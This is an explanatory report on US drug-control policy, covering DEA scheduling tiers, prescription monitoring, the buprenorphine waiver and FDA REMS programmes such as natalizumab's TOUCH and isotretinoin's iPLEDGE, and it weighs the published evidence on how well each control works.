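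The DEA gave notice of a narrower rule in October. Under HHS's recommended thresholds, Schedule I would cover solid products with more than 1 milligram per gram of either substance or the two combined. It would also cover products with less than 100 parts of mitragynine, kratom's main alkaloid, to one part of those substances. The figures come from *Department of Justice Announces Updates to Emergency Scheduling Actions for 7-OH* (2026), a government release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The thresholds are much more precise than a simple ban, but setting them took months of extra analysis.

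The analogue law of 1986 applies without a scheduling decision. It treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, its effect is also similar (or the seller claims that it is), and it is intended for human consumption. Prosecutors can therefore use the law against a chemical on the day it first appears. But Congress did not define "substantially similar", so prosecutors have to argue the chemistry again in each case, and expert witnesses can disagree. A chemist who wants to follow the law may not be able to tell in advance whether it covers a new compound. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

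Class-wide scheduling removes that uncertainty by naming a chemical family. In February 2018 the DEA used its temporary scheduling power to put all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, defining them by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule. A chemist can check whether a new compound fits that definition without waiting for a jury to decide. But because the definition is based only on structure, it can cover chemicals that are harmless, or even useful as treatments for overdose.

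Nobody evaluated the whole family of fentanyl analogs. An HHS official testified in 2020 that the FDA had never produced an eight-factor analysis of the class and that one "might not be feasible", according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) puts the family at up to 24 million chemicals, though almost all of these must be compounds that nobody has made. Congress kept the temporary order in force for seven years, then made the control permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. The act also simplified registration for some Schedule I research, which reduces the harm of including a useful compound by mistake.

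### What happened when hydrocodone moved up a tier

The 1970 act put pure hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, in Schedule II, but put pills that combined it with another painkiller, such as Vicodin, in the less strict Schedule III. These combinations became some of the most widely prescribed medicines in the country. In 1999, a doctor petitioned the DEA to move them to Schedule II. HHS recommended against the move in 2008 but supported it in 2013. The stricter rules took effect on 6 October 2014, fifteen years after the petition.

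Patients could no longer get refills, and in most cases doctors could no longer phone a prescription in to the pharmacy. In a 2016 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Christopher Jones and colleagues compared the twelve months before the change with the twelve months after. Prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations fell by 22 percent, or about 26 million, and the number of tablets fell by 16 percent. Lost refills accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall in prescriptions.

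Most of the drop therefore came from a rule that applied automatically, rather than from doctors deciding that fewer patients needed the drug. The number of tablets is a better measure of supply, and it fell less than the number of prescriptions because the average prescription grew by about 8 percent. Doctors who can't authorise refills have a reason to prescribe more tablets the first time.

In a 2018 paper in *JAMA Surgery*, Joseph Habbouche and colleagues found that pattern among about 22,000 surgery patients in Michigan. After the change, the first prescription grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets. Fewer patients got a refill, and the total amount of opioid patients received in the month after surgery did not change significantly. For these patients, the stricter tier mainly moved pills from the refill to the first prescription, and any pills they did not need were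 left over at home.

Some doctors also switched to other opioid painkillers. Jones and colleagues found that prescriptions for these drugs rose by about 5 percent, which offset only a small part of the decline. The new schedule probably did reduce the total supply of prescription opioids, but by less than the headline figure. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new schedule from that of growing caution about opioids in the same years.

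Illegal sellers replaced some of the lost supply. In a 2018 *BMJ* study of online drug markets, James Martin and colleagues found that prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales by American sellers by July 2016, about twice the share their model predicted without the schedule change. Sales of prescription sedatives and stimulants showed no similar jump, so general growth in online dealing is a less likely explanation. Because the study covers only one kind of illegal market, it cannot show how many former patients turned to dealers.

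### Tracking prescriptions across doctors

The schedule limits each prescription but does not stop a patient from collecting several from different doctors. States have tried to prevent this with prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases in which pharmacies record the controlled drugs they dispense. A doctor can check the database before prescribing to see which controlled drugs a patient has already received.

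Early programmes mostly let doctors decide whether to check the database, and many did not. In a 2018 paper, the economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, to compare states with and without a duty to check. They found that laws requiring doctors to consult the database reduced signs of misuse, such as patients who used many prescribers, but databases without that requirement had no measurable effect. A registry therefore does little unless the person who controls access has to use it.

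The effect on deaths is less clear. A 2018 review of 17 studies by David Fink and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found only low-strength evidence that the programmes reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that looked at heroin found that heroin overdoses increased after a state introduced its database. Someone who is already dependent on opioids still needs a supply after a doctor refuses to prescribe them, and an illegal drug of unknown strength is more dangerous than a pill from a pharmacy.

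National figures are consistent with that worry. Opioid prescribing per person fell by almost half between 2012 and 2020, while annual deaths from all drug overdoses rose from about 41,000 in 2012 to more than 100,000 in 2021. Most of the increase came from illegally made fentanyl, which would have spread to some extent whatever doctors did, so the restrictions caused at most part of the rise. Tighter controls may also have kept some people from becoming dependent, a benefit that would take years to appear. But a regulator who counted only prescriptions would have judged the policy a success while overdose deaths reached record levels.

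### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid, but it relieves withdrawal and cravings and lowers the risk of a fatal overdose in people addicted to stronger ones. It is in Schedule III, so any doctor registered with the DEA could prescribe it for pain. It was harder to prescribe for addiction, the use that saved the most lives, because a law passed in 2000 required doctors to get a separate waiver. They had to complete eight hours of training, and at first they could treat no more than 30 patients at a time.

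Congress abolished the waiver at the end of December 2022. Supporters expected many more patients to get treatment. In an early study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues found that more clinicians prescribed buprenorphine after the change, but the number of patients filling prescriptions hardly changed.

The waiver may never have been the main obstacle. Many doctors do not want to treat addiction, some pharmacies are reluctant to stock the drug, and regulators had already dropped the training requirement in 2021 for doctors with few patients. Two decades of special rules may also have led doctors to see buprenorphine as a job for specialists, a view that could outlast the rules. The early data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a regulator who removes a barrier late should not expect use to rise immediately.

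Congress replaced the waiver with a broader but lighter condition, a one-time requirement of eight hours of training on substance use disorders for nearly every practitioner who registers with the DEA, whichever controlled drugs they prescribe. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA does not adequately verify that practitioners have completed the training. An unverified condition takes up the time of honest practitioners without stopping those who ignore it.

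### Drugs in the wrong tier

Placing a drug in Schedule I makes it harder to produce the evidence for moving it out. To study a Schedule I drug, a scientist typically needs a separate DEA registration, official review of the research plan, and secure storage that inspectors may check. Suitable supplies can also be hard to get. For about fifty years, the University of Mississippi was the only institution federally permitted to grow marijuana for research, and scientists complained that its plants did not resemble what people used.

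A company with a patentable product and money for trials can still overcome these restrictions. In 2018 the FDA approved a medicine made from cannabidiol, a compound in the cannabis plant, and the DEA put it in Schedule V a few months later. The restrictions are a greater obstacle for university researchers and for research on plants or old chemicals that no company can own, and they delay results even when they do not prevent them.

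Marijuana has been the longest test of whether officials will correct a drug's schedule. When HHS compared it with other drugs, marijuana ranked at or near the bottom on measures such as overdose deaths and hospital visits, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine were usually at the top. HHS acknowledged that these harm rankings did not consistently match the drugs' schedules. Each drug has different users and causes different injuries, so they can't all be ranked on a single scale. HHS recommended Schedule III after weighing all the evidence together, a reasonable method but one that leaves plenty of room for judgment.

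The Justice Department proposed that move for all marijuana in May 2024 but did not complete it. An April 2026 order limited to medical marijuana took effect immediately because the department used another shortcut. When a treaty requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General can choose its schedule without the usual findings or procedure. The department still relied on HHS's 2023 review, partly because a 1977 court decision suggests that it cannot always skip such a review.

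The speed made the order less precise. It treats a state licence as a sign of medical use and lets dispensaries supply patients who have a state certificate instead of a prescription, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains. Moving a drug to another schedule also changes how other laws apply to it. Businesses that illegally sell Schedule I or II drugs cannot deduct ordinary expenses from their federal taxes, so for many marijuana companies the main benefit of Schedule III is a lower tax bill.

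The effort to move the rest has gone more slowly. A DEA administrative law judge heard eleven days of testimony in June and July 2026. The DEA admitted seven outside parties, all of them opposed to the change, and turned away at least some supporters because the rule would not harm them. The judge paused the case in September after opponents cited the GAO report. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written argument, as Angell (2026) reports in *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*. The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November, but the judge had not yet made his recommendation. The head of the DEA must then review it, and a court challenge could follow.

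The April order is already changing the market, though it faces a court challenge of its own. By mid-November the DEA had registered more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to the FDA Law Blog. On 30 October it issued guidance that would have stopped businesses with pending applications from trading with suppliers and customers outside the federal system after 29 November. Companies warned of closures and disruption for patients. On 25 November a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the restrictions while it considered the companies' request for a longer pause (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). The court did not rule on whether they were lawful.

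## Writing the conditions of access: the parts of a REMS

Every Schedule II drug is subject to the same rules on order forms and vaults and the same ban on refills, whatever its dangers. By contrast, the FDA and a sponsor design a REMS for specific serious risks, such as birth defects or a brain infection, of one drug or a few closely related ones. The conditions can therefore fit the danger closely, but a clinic that prescribes five such drugs may have to learn five sets of rules.

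### From voluntary plans to section 505-1

Restricted drug programmes existed before the law that now governs them. Manufacturers were already educating patients and doctors and limiting distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service. These programmes developed one drug at a time. Xyrem's single central pharmacy, for example, dates from 2002. In March 2005 the FDA issued guidance that gave such programmes a common form, the risk minimisation action plan.

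Buddha and Rodriguez-Chavez's *Evolving REMS for Complex Therapies* describes these plans as voluntary, though companies were less free to refuse one before approval than after it. A company waiting for a decision could hardly refuse a plan the FDA wanted, since the agency could reject its application. Once the drug was on sale, the FDA's main threat was to seek its withdrawal, which would also take it away from patients who were doing well on it.

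The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 added section 505-1 to the drug statute, which lets the FDA require a REMS before or after approval. When the section took effect in March 2008, the FDA (2008) published a list of older drugs whose existing restrictions would count as an approved REMS. Drugs with only a patient leaflet or a communication plan for doctors did not qualify. RAPS's textbook *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* notes that adjusting a REMS is easier than withdrawing a product, which suits both the manufacturer and the FDA.

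### How the FDA decides

The overall test is whether a REMS is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. When it applies this test to a new drug, the FDA must consider six factors:

1. The number of people likely to use the drug.
2. The seriousness of the disease.
3. The benefit that patients can expect.
4. The length of treatment.
5. The seriousness of the drug's known or possible harms, and how often the same harms occur anyway in the people likely to take it.
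6. Whether the drug is a "new molecular entity", meaning roughly that its active ingredient is new.

The law gives these factors no weights, and the first can count for or against requiring a REMS. More users means more people at risk, but also more people who must go through the programme's checks. The background rate in the fifth factor matters because some elderly heart patients, for example, will have heart attacks whatever they take. A new ingredient is a reason for caution because trials may have been too small to reveal a rare harm.

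After approval, the FDA can impose a REMS only if it learns of new safety information, such as trial results or reports of side effects. The sponsor then normally has 120 days to propose a programme, and the agency normally has 180 days to act on it.

The FDA must meet a stricter test to require ETASU, the binding conditions. The drug must be effective but carry a serious risk, such as death, hospitalization, lasting disability or birth defects, and the FDA must conclude that without ETASU it could not approve the drug or would have to withdraw it. If the FDA first approved the drug without ETASU, it must also find that less restrictive measures would not be enough.

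In law, then, the alternative to a strict REMS is no drug. The FDA similarly tells patients that REMS give them access to medicines that would otherwise be unavailable. The standard is demanding, but outsiders can rarely test whether the agency has met it, because nobody sees what the FDA would have done if it could not impose conditions. A patient who believes a clear warning would have been enough therefore has little evidence for that view.

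### Leaflets, letters and packaging

A medication guide is a plain-language handout that patients receive with the drug. It suits risks that patients can control themselves. In 2012, FDA's *Approved Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* listed a medication guide as the only tool for AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Men who use the gel have to keep children from touching the treated skin.

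A communication plan informs health professionals through letters, medical journals or professional societies. In the 2012 list, it is the only tool for Ampyra, which helps people with multiple sclerosis walk. For the immune-system drugs Stelara and Actemra, the plans included notices in medical journals, according to FDA's *Background Materials for REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting*. Sponsors typically place these notices in journals for the specialists most likely to prescribe the drug.

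In 2018 Congress let the FDA require special packaging or a means of disposal for drugs with a serious risk of overdose or abuse. Makers of opioid painkillers must now provide prepaid envelopes for patients to mail back unused pills. If patients use them, the envelopes get rid of the pills left over from long first prescriptions.

A sponsor can prove that it sent a letter but not that a doctor read it. Sterling's product cards for Aralen had the same weakness. The lighter tools work best when the reader has a reason to act on the information and can do so alone. In 2011 the FDA decided to end REMS that contained only a medication guide, though it still approves such guides as part of a drug's ordinary labelling.

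### The six binding conditions

The statute lists six kinds of ETASU, which regulators label A to F. The FDA can require one or combine several.

| Condition | Failure it is meant to stop | A drug that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Training or certification of prescribers | A doctor who does not understand the risk prescribes the drug | Xyrem |
| B. Certification of pharmacies and other dispensers | A pharmacy supplies the drug without making the required checks | Lenalidomide, a cancer drug |
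| C. Limits on the setting | A patient has a dangerous reaction where nobody can treat it | Lemtrada, for multiple sclerosis |
| D. Evidence of safe-use conditions, such as a test result | A patient gets the drug although a test is missing or shows danger | Isotretinoin |
| E. Monitoring of each patient | An injury begins after the dose and nobody notices in time | Zyprexa Relprevv |
| F. Enrolment in a registry | The sponsor loses track of who takes the drug and what happens to them | Natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease |

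Certifying prescribers does little unless pharmacies check the certification, because a doctor who has skipped the training can still write a prescription. Lenalidomide is chemically related to thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, and its programme uses two numbers to connect the prescriber's certification to the pharmacy's check. According to Lenalidomide REMS, a guide for pharmacies, each prescription carries an authorisation number. Before filling it, the pharmacy contacts the programme, enters its own identification number, the authorisation number and the quantity of capsules, and obtains a confirmation number. A forged or outdated prescription should fail at that point, even if the pharmacist has no reason to suspect it.

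Evidence of safe use and monitoring both often involve medical tests, but at different times. A pharmacy can require evidence of safe use, such as a test result, before it dispenses a drug. Monitoring after an injection cannot undo the dose, so it helps only if staff can recognise and treat a reaction, as staff at Zyprexa Relprevv's certified facilities must be able to do.

A registry, like a state's prescription database, restricts access only if someone has to check it before dispensing the drug. Otherwise it is mainly a research tool. Because it records how many people took the drug and how many were injured, researchers can use it to work out how common a harm is.

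The law lets the FDA add an "implementation system" to conditions B, C and D, under which the sponsor takes reasonable steps to monitor how well doctors, pharmacists and others carry out those conditions and works to improve their performance. These conditions govern dispensing, which a sponsor can monitor fairly easily because it can stop supplying a pharmacy or clinic that ignores the rules. It has no similar way to monitor the conversation in which a doctor explains the risk.

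### How many drugs have a REMS

There were about 75 programmes in late 2014, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article that gives the FDA's perspective to family doctors. Of these, 36 only provided information and 39, or 52 percent, had ETASU. By 2022 the share with ETASU had reached 90 percent, according to LexisNexis Reed Tech, a company that sells regulatory services to drug makers. If that share still held when an FDA official counted 67 active programmes in 2024, about 60 of them had ETASU, which is about half more than in 2014 even though the total had fallen.

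The 2024 count is now out of date. In June 2025 the FDA removed the clozapine programme (FDA, 2025). It also ended the programmes for a group of cancer treatments made from patients' own immune cells (FDA, 2025). FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information* lists several more removals in a class of blood-vessel drugs. New drugs have also joined the list (eleven in roughly a year before the 2024 count), so subtracting the removals from 67 would not give today's total.

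A programme can leave the active list without ending. FDA's *User Manual for Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) Public Dashboard* (2024) counts a REMS as deactivated if the agency found it unnecessary, the drug left the market, or the programme merged into a system shared by several companies. In the last case, patients and doctors may face the same conditions as before. Programmes also change often while active. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* records more than 700 approved modifications since 2008, over twice the number of programmes.

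### Legal limits on the conditions

Congress worried that conditions could keep a drug from the patients it was meant for. Section 505-1 therefore requires ETASU to be commensurate with the specific serious risk listed on the drug's label, so an unlisted risk cannot justify a condition. The FDA must also publish an explanation of how a condition will reduce the risk within 30 days of imposing it.

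The conditions must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", considering the risk. The FDA must particularly consider patients who have serious or life-threatening diseases, who have trouble reaching health care, such as those in rural areas, or who have functional limitations. Doctors in remote areas must be able to get any required training online, by post or in some other widely available form, at a reasonable cost. But the law does not specify how long a delay, or how many patients losing access, would make a burden undue. Critics therefore have no figure to cite, and the FDA can defend almost any condition if the risk is frightening enough.

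The statute is more concrete about the burden on clinics and pharmacies. As far as practicable, conditions must match those for other drugs with similar risks and work with the systems that pharmacies and distributors already use. In April 2026 the FDA approved changes that brought the lenalidomide programme's documents and pharmacy training into line with those for two closely related drugs, thalidomide and pomalidomide. A pharmacist who handles all three should no longer have to remember small differences between the programmes. Although the changes were largely editorial, the FDA took 179 days to approve them, one day less than the usual legal limit. Designers who expect to correct a scheme's mistakes later should allow for similar delays.

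A timetable for assessments is the only part that every REMS must contain. The sponsor has to submit an assessment within 18 months of approval, another within three years and another in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more, or end them after three years if it judges that the sponsor is managing the risks adequately. Each assessment must consider whether the programme is meeting each goal or needs to change. Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to order an assessment just to find out whether it could reduce the programme's burden on health care.

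Congress originally told the agency to have outside advisers review the conditions for at least one drug every year. In 2016 Congress replaced "at least annually" with "periodically", so the independent review no longer has a fixed schedule. The sponsor's own assessments still have fixed dates.

### Who pays and who can punish whom

The sponsor pays for the programme, including the forms, database, audits and assessments. To sell the drug for a new use, it has to examine whether the conditions still suit the risk.

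Complying with a REMS takes staff time at clinics and pharmacies. The FDA says that some hospitals and practices have trained someone to handle the paperwork or set aside hours for it. A large hospital can do that more easily than a doctor with two patients on the drug, who may decide that certification is not worth the trouble. Neither the sponsor's accounts nor a count of completed forms would show this burden.

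The FDA can refuse to approve a drug without an acceptable REMS and can order changes to it later. Federal law treats a drug sold in breach of its REMS as misbranded, and sponsors that violate the requirements can face civil fines. Withdrawing the drug is the heaviest sanction, but doing so would hurt every patient who depends on it, so it is a poor response to a violation such as a missed audit.

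The FDA has much less power over doctors than over sponsors, because the states license doctors and section 505-1 binds only the sponsor. If a certified prescriber signs the forms without counselling patients, the FDA cannot fine that doctor under the REMS law. It can press the sponsor to act, and the sponsor can remove the doctor from the programme.

Under that arrangement, a company must police its own customers, and it loses sales when it removes a busy prescriber. It also has reason to be strict, because a scandal could lead to lawsuits and the loss of the drug's approval, but those losses are uncertain, while the lost sales are immediate. The FDA guards against this mainly by making sponsors disclose what they do. In the 2026 lenalidomide letter, it recommended that the company submit, within 60 days, its plans for conducting audits and handling violations.

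### Natalizumab from enrolment to infusion

Natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, raises the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral infection of the brain that usually leads to death or severe disability. The risk depends on whether the patient has antibodies to the virus, how long treatment has lasted and whether the patient took immune-suppressing drugs beforehand. Under the FDA label, doctors should stop treatment at the first sign of PML.

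Natalizumab went on sale in 2004 and was withdrawn the next year after patients developed the infection. Investigators then re-examined people from the earlier trials and found no more cases. In March 2006 the FDA's advisers recommended bringing the drug back with mandatory registration and regular follow-up, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*. Biogen proposed the TOUCH Prescribing Program in response. Every American patient on the drug since 2006 has been enrolled in it, according to Biogen's *The TOUCH Prescribing Program*.

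Before treatment begins, the prescriber enrols in the programme, and doctor and patient go through the risks together and sign a form. The infusion clinic and the pharmacy enrol separately, and pharmacy staff must complete training. A certified pharmacy can send the drug only to an authorised infusion site or to a patient's home for an infusion there, according to *What is the Tysabri Touch Prescribing Program?*, a guide on Drugs.com. Unlike Xyrem, which patients take unobserved, natalizumab is given by a health professional, so it is unlikely to reach anyone else.

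Before each infusion, a nurse uses a checklist to ask the patient about new symptoms that might be PML, a brain infection, and about illnesses or medicines that weaken the immune system. If the patient answers yes to any question, the nurse must get the prescriber's authorisation before going ahead. If the prescriber cannot be reached, Biogen Idec's *Pre-infusion Patient Checklist* (2013) requires the nurse to withhold the infusion, ask the patient to contact the prescriber and rebook as soon as possible, and keep trying to reach the prescriber. The prescriber must also confirm the next infusion. This can delay treatment, but a delay is safer than an infusion that could worsen PML.

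The site sends the completed checklist to Biogen within one business day, whether or not the patient received the drug. Permission to continue treatment expires, so the prescriber must regularly report on the patient's condition and authorise further treatment. The prescriber also fills in one questionnaire when a patient stops taking natalizumab and another six months later, which can reveal infections that appear after the last dose.

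Biogen has to report to the FDA where these steps fail. In its April 2023 letter on the programme, the FDA asks for the numbers of people who received the drug without being enrolled, infusions given without a doctor's authorisation, and infusions given after permission had expired. It also asks how long a "yes" on the checklist delayed treatment, which measures part of the programme's burden. Biogen must report its audits and which prescribers, sites and pharmacies it removed, with its reasons. It must also report on the harm itself, including new cases of PML and the estimated rate for patients with different combinations of the three risk factors.

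The same letter relaxed the limit on setting by approving infusions at home. The FDA told Biogen to report unenrolled patients and checklist results separately for home and clinic infusions, so that the next assessment would show whether nurses followed the rules as closely at home as in a clinic.

The checklist still relies on what patients notice and choose to report. Early PML can affect thinking, so patients may miss symptoms, and those who fear losing an effective drug may play them down. A laboratory result is harder to distort, and for drugs that cause birth defects, the FDA can require a negative pregnancy test before patients receive each supply.

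## Checking conditions before every release: isotretinoin

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that antibiotics and other treatments have not, but it causes severe birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. Roche began selling it in the United States in 1982 as Accutane, and it became far more widely used than most drugs with comparable dangers. Abroms, Maibach and colleagues (2006), in *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, put American use at over 1.4 million prescriptions a year, about half of them for women and girls. Many patients had milder acne than the label covers. More than 2,000 pregnancies had been exposed to the drug since its launch, and most of them ended in miscarriage or abortion.

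### From warnings to a registry

Roche's animal research had led it to expect birth defects, so the first label warned against pregnancy. By October 1983 the company had received seven reports of malformed fetuses. It put the warning in bold, wrote to prescribers and sent red warning stickers for the bottles, but the reports kept coming.

In 1988 the FDA called for stronger measures, and Roche produced the Pregnancy Prevention Program. Before prescribing, a doctor was supposed to get a signed consent form, order a pregnancy test and have the patient choose two reliable forms of contraception, unless she said she was abstinent. The package insert listed these steps as requirements, but nobody checked whether doctors followed them.

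In a survey that Roche sponsored, 99 percent of women remembered being told to avoid pregnancy, yet 36 percent had not had a pregnancy test before starting treatment. The survey found 3.4 pregnancies per 1,000 courses, and a later study found 2.8. The women in the survey had volunteered and were probably more careful than average, so the true rate may have been higher. In another study of 14 women who became pregnant on the drug, eight had used no contraception and five had used only one method. The FDA concluded that a voluntary programme based on information did not change behaviour enough.

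The next programme, in 2002, was the System to Manage Accutane Related Teratogenicity, or SMART (a teratogen is a substance that causes birth defects). It required a second negative pregnancy test and a yellow sticker on every prescription, and pharmacists could not fill a prescription without the sticker. Doctors received the stickers after signing a letter that set out their duties, and each sticker was supposed to show that the patient had tested negative and chosen her contraception.

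A pharmacist could see the sticker but could not tell whether the doctor had ordered the tests. In an evaluation of SMART, 92 percent of women recalled a sticker on their prescription, but 34 percent of those who could become pregnant had not had both tests, and 54 percent of those who were not abstinent did not use two forms of contraception. Abroms and colleagues report that testing and contraception had improved since the 1988 programme, but the pregnancy rate was not substantially lower.

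*iPLEDGE Weaknesses*, an article in a dermatology journal, traces the third programme, iPLEDGE, to a February 2004 meeting of two FDA advisory committees. The four companies that then made isotretinoin built it jointly, and it became mandatory on 1 March 2006. Every wholesaler, pharmacy, prescriber and patient, male or female, had to enrol in one database, and a pharmacist could dispense the drug only if the database showed that prescriber and patient had met every requirement. The FDA turned iPLEDGE into a REMS in 2010 but changed little for its users, according to the agency's log of notices about the programme, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

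### One month in iPLEDGE

A patient who can become pregnant spends at least 30 days preparing for her first capsule. She enrols, signs a consent form and has two negative pregnancy tests. She also starts using two forms of contraception at once or declares complete abstinence, as *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* explains in its comparison of the American and European rules. After that, each month of treatment follows the same sequence:

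1. The patient takes a pregnancy test.
2. Her doctor counsels her again, then enters the test result and her two contraceptive methods in the database.
3. She logs in, enters the same two methods and answers questions about the risk of birth defects. If her methods do not match the doctor's entry, she cannot get the drug.
4. She goes to a pharmacy within a seven-day window. The pharmacist asks the database for a risk management authorisation, a number that confirms that she and her doctor have completed their steps.
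5. The pharmacist gives her a medication guide and no more than 30 days' supply.

Isotretinoin prescriptions cannot be refilled. Each supply needs a new prescription and a new authorisation, according to the National Community Pharmacists Association's notice *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026). A course lasts five or six months, and the patient must keep using contraception for 30 days after it ends.

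The pregnancy test is the only step that produces evidence about the patient's body. For contraception, the database holds two matching statements about what she plans to use, and it doesn't show whether a couple forget or run out. Abroms and colleagues also criticised the monthly questions for covering what nearly every patient already knew, that she must not become pregnant. They wanted the questions to check whether she could use her chosen methods correctly. The programme's website offered little help with that, as it had only a small amount of educational text, in small type and at a reading level well above the average adult's.

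### What happened to the pregnancy rate

Kaiser Permanente, a large California health system, had already tried the central idea of iPLEDGE. It recorded every isotretinoin prescription electronically and required a documented pregnancy test each time a pharmacy dispensed the drug. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (Cheetham et al., 2006) compared patients before and after that change. More women had tests after it, but the fetal exposure rate was 0.21 percent before and 0.23 percent after. The most common reason for an exposure was that the patient had not used two forms of contraception.

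Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) compared iPLEDGE with SMART at Kaiser in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*. They followed all 8,344 women who could become pregnant and filled an isotretinoin prescription between March 2004 and February 2008, and checked medical charts to confirm each exposure. The women took 9,912 courses of the drug, and 29 pregnancies were exposed to it. The rate of exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that chance could easily explain.

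The study is too small to show that iPLEDGE had no effect. The estimated risk under iPLEDGE was 0.76 times the risk under SMART, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61, so the data fit anything from a cut of nearly two-thirds to an increase of 61 percent. By a standard calculation, a study would need more than 200,000 courses under each programme to reliably detect a fall as small as the one at Kaiser. Kaiser's patients may also have had less to gain than others, because their pharmacies had begun linking tests to dispensing earlier.

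The timing of exposures is one reason to expect pregnancy tests to have a modest effect. Under SMART, an estimated 13 percent of exposed pregnancies had begun before treatment and 32 percent began in the month after it, which leaves a little over half that began during treatment. A test before the first dose can prevent exposure in the first group. Monthly tests detect pregnancies that begin during treatment only after the fetus has been exposed, though they can prevent further exposure. After the last supply has been dispensed, pharmacists can no longer prevent exposure by withholding the drug.

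The dermatologist Steven Feldman, replying to Abroms and colleagues in the same debate, similarly argued that catching a pregnancy early does not undo the exposure. He also wondered whether regular tests gave some patients a false sense of safety. He expected iPLEDGE to help with women who were already pregnant, but objected that nobody had tested whether it lowered the risk before imposing it, and that its paperwork took up time doctors could have spent warning patients.

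Canada's programme, which is voluntary, offers a rough comparison. It involves written consent, two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a paper about press coverage of Canadian drug research, summarises a study of 59,271 women in four provinces. Between 24 and 33 percent used oral contraceptives during treatment. There were 186 to 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses of treatment, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy. Kaiser's rate under iPLEDGE is in the middle of that range.

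The two countries' patients and records differ, so this comparison does not show that the voluntary programme works as well. The Canadian count rose to 1,473 when the researchers extended their follow-up to cover the full length of a pregnancy, so these rates depend heavily on the method of counting. Still, if authorising every supply had cut exposures drastically, the gap between the two countries would probably be clearer.

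### Why falling reports do not settle it

National figures look better for iPLEDGE. From 1997 to 2017, doctors, patients and manufacturers told the FDA of 6,740 pregnancies among women exposed to isotretinoin, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events* (Tkachenko, Singer and colleagues, 2019). Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE became mandatory, and fell to between 218 and 310 a year after 2011, according to the Harvard Gazette. Reported abortions and fetal defects also fell.

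Starting the comparison in 2006 probably exaggerates the improvement. iPLEDGE included a registry for patients who became pregnant, so manufacturers could learn about pregnancies that would otherwise have gone unreported. Reports could have jumped that year even if the number of pregnancies had not.

The number of pregnancies also falls when fewer women take the drug. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of insurance claims from 2004 to 2008 that found fewer isotretinoin prescriptions after iPLEDGE began. (The same review wrongly reports that exposures at Kaiser fell significantly.) The reported pregnancy rate, which accounts for the number of patients, fell less than the count. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports a rate of 0.65 percent in the programme's first year and between 0.3 and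 0.5 percent later, a drop of roughly a quarter to a half, compared with at least 60 percent for the count.

iPLEDGE may have caused some of the decline in prescriptions. If the paperwork put off women with mild acne who had other options, it prevented exposures and did them little harm. But it may also have prevented exposures by putting off women with severe acne, who then went untreated. Pregnancy reports can't be used to tell these cases apart.

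In an editorial on the study by Tkachenko and colleagues, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler listed other possible causes, according to The Hospitalist's *Fetal exposure to isotretinoin still persists 'at unacceptable levels'*. More women were using long-acting contraception such as implants, education about contraception may have helped, and doctors may have tired of filing reports. The claims study found only a small, brief rise in contraceptive use among isotretinoin patients right after iPLEDGE began, which makes it less likely that the programme itself improved contraception.

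The studies suggest that exposed pregnancies became less common nationally while iPLEDGE was running, but the programme's contribution is unknown. Reports stopped falling by about 2011, although the checks continued every month. The trade publication Dermatology Times (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it calls the programme effective in mitigating exposed pregnancies.

### Missed windows and the 2021 failure

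iPLEDGE was burdensome from its launch. According to Abroms and colleagues, the companies made it compulsory before testing it enough and consulted little with the people who would have to use it. Dermatologists complained about technical faults, poor telephone support and rules they found confusing.

The seven-day pickup window caused trouble long after that. A new patient who missed her first window, having already waited 30 days to start, could not just take another test and had to wait 19 more days. Doctors called this rule the 19-day lockout. The dermatologist John Barbieri said in MDedge's *FDA mandates five changes to iPLEDGE program for isotretinoin* that insurers and pharmacies commonly caused the pickup delays, through no fault of the patient.

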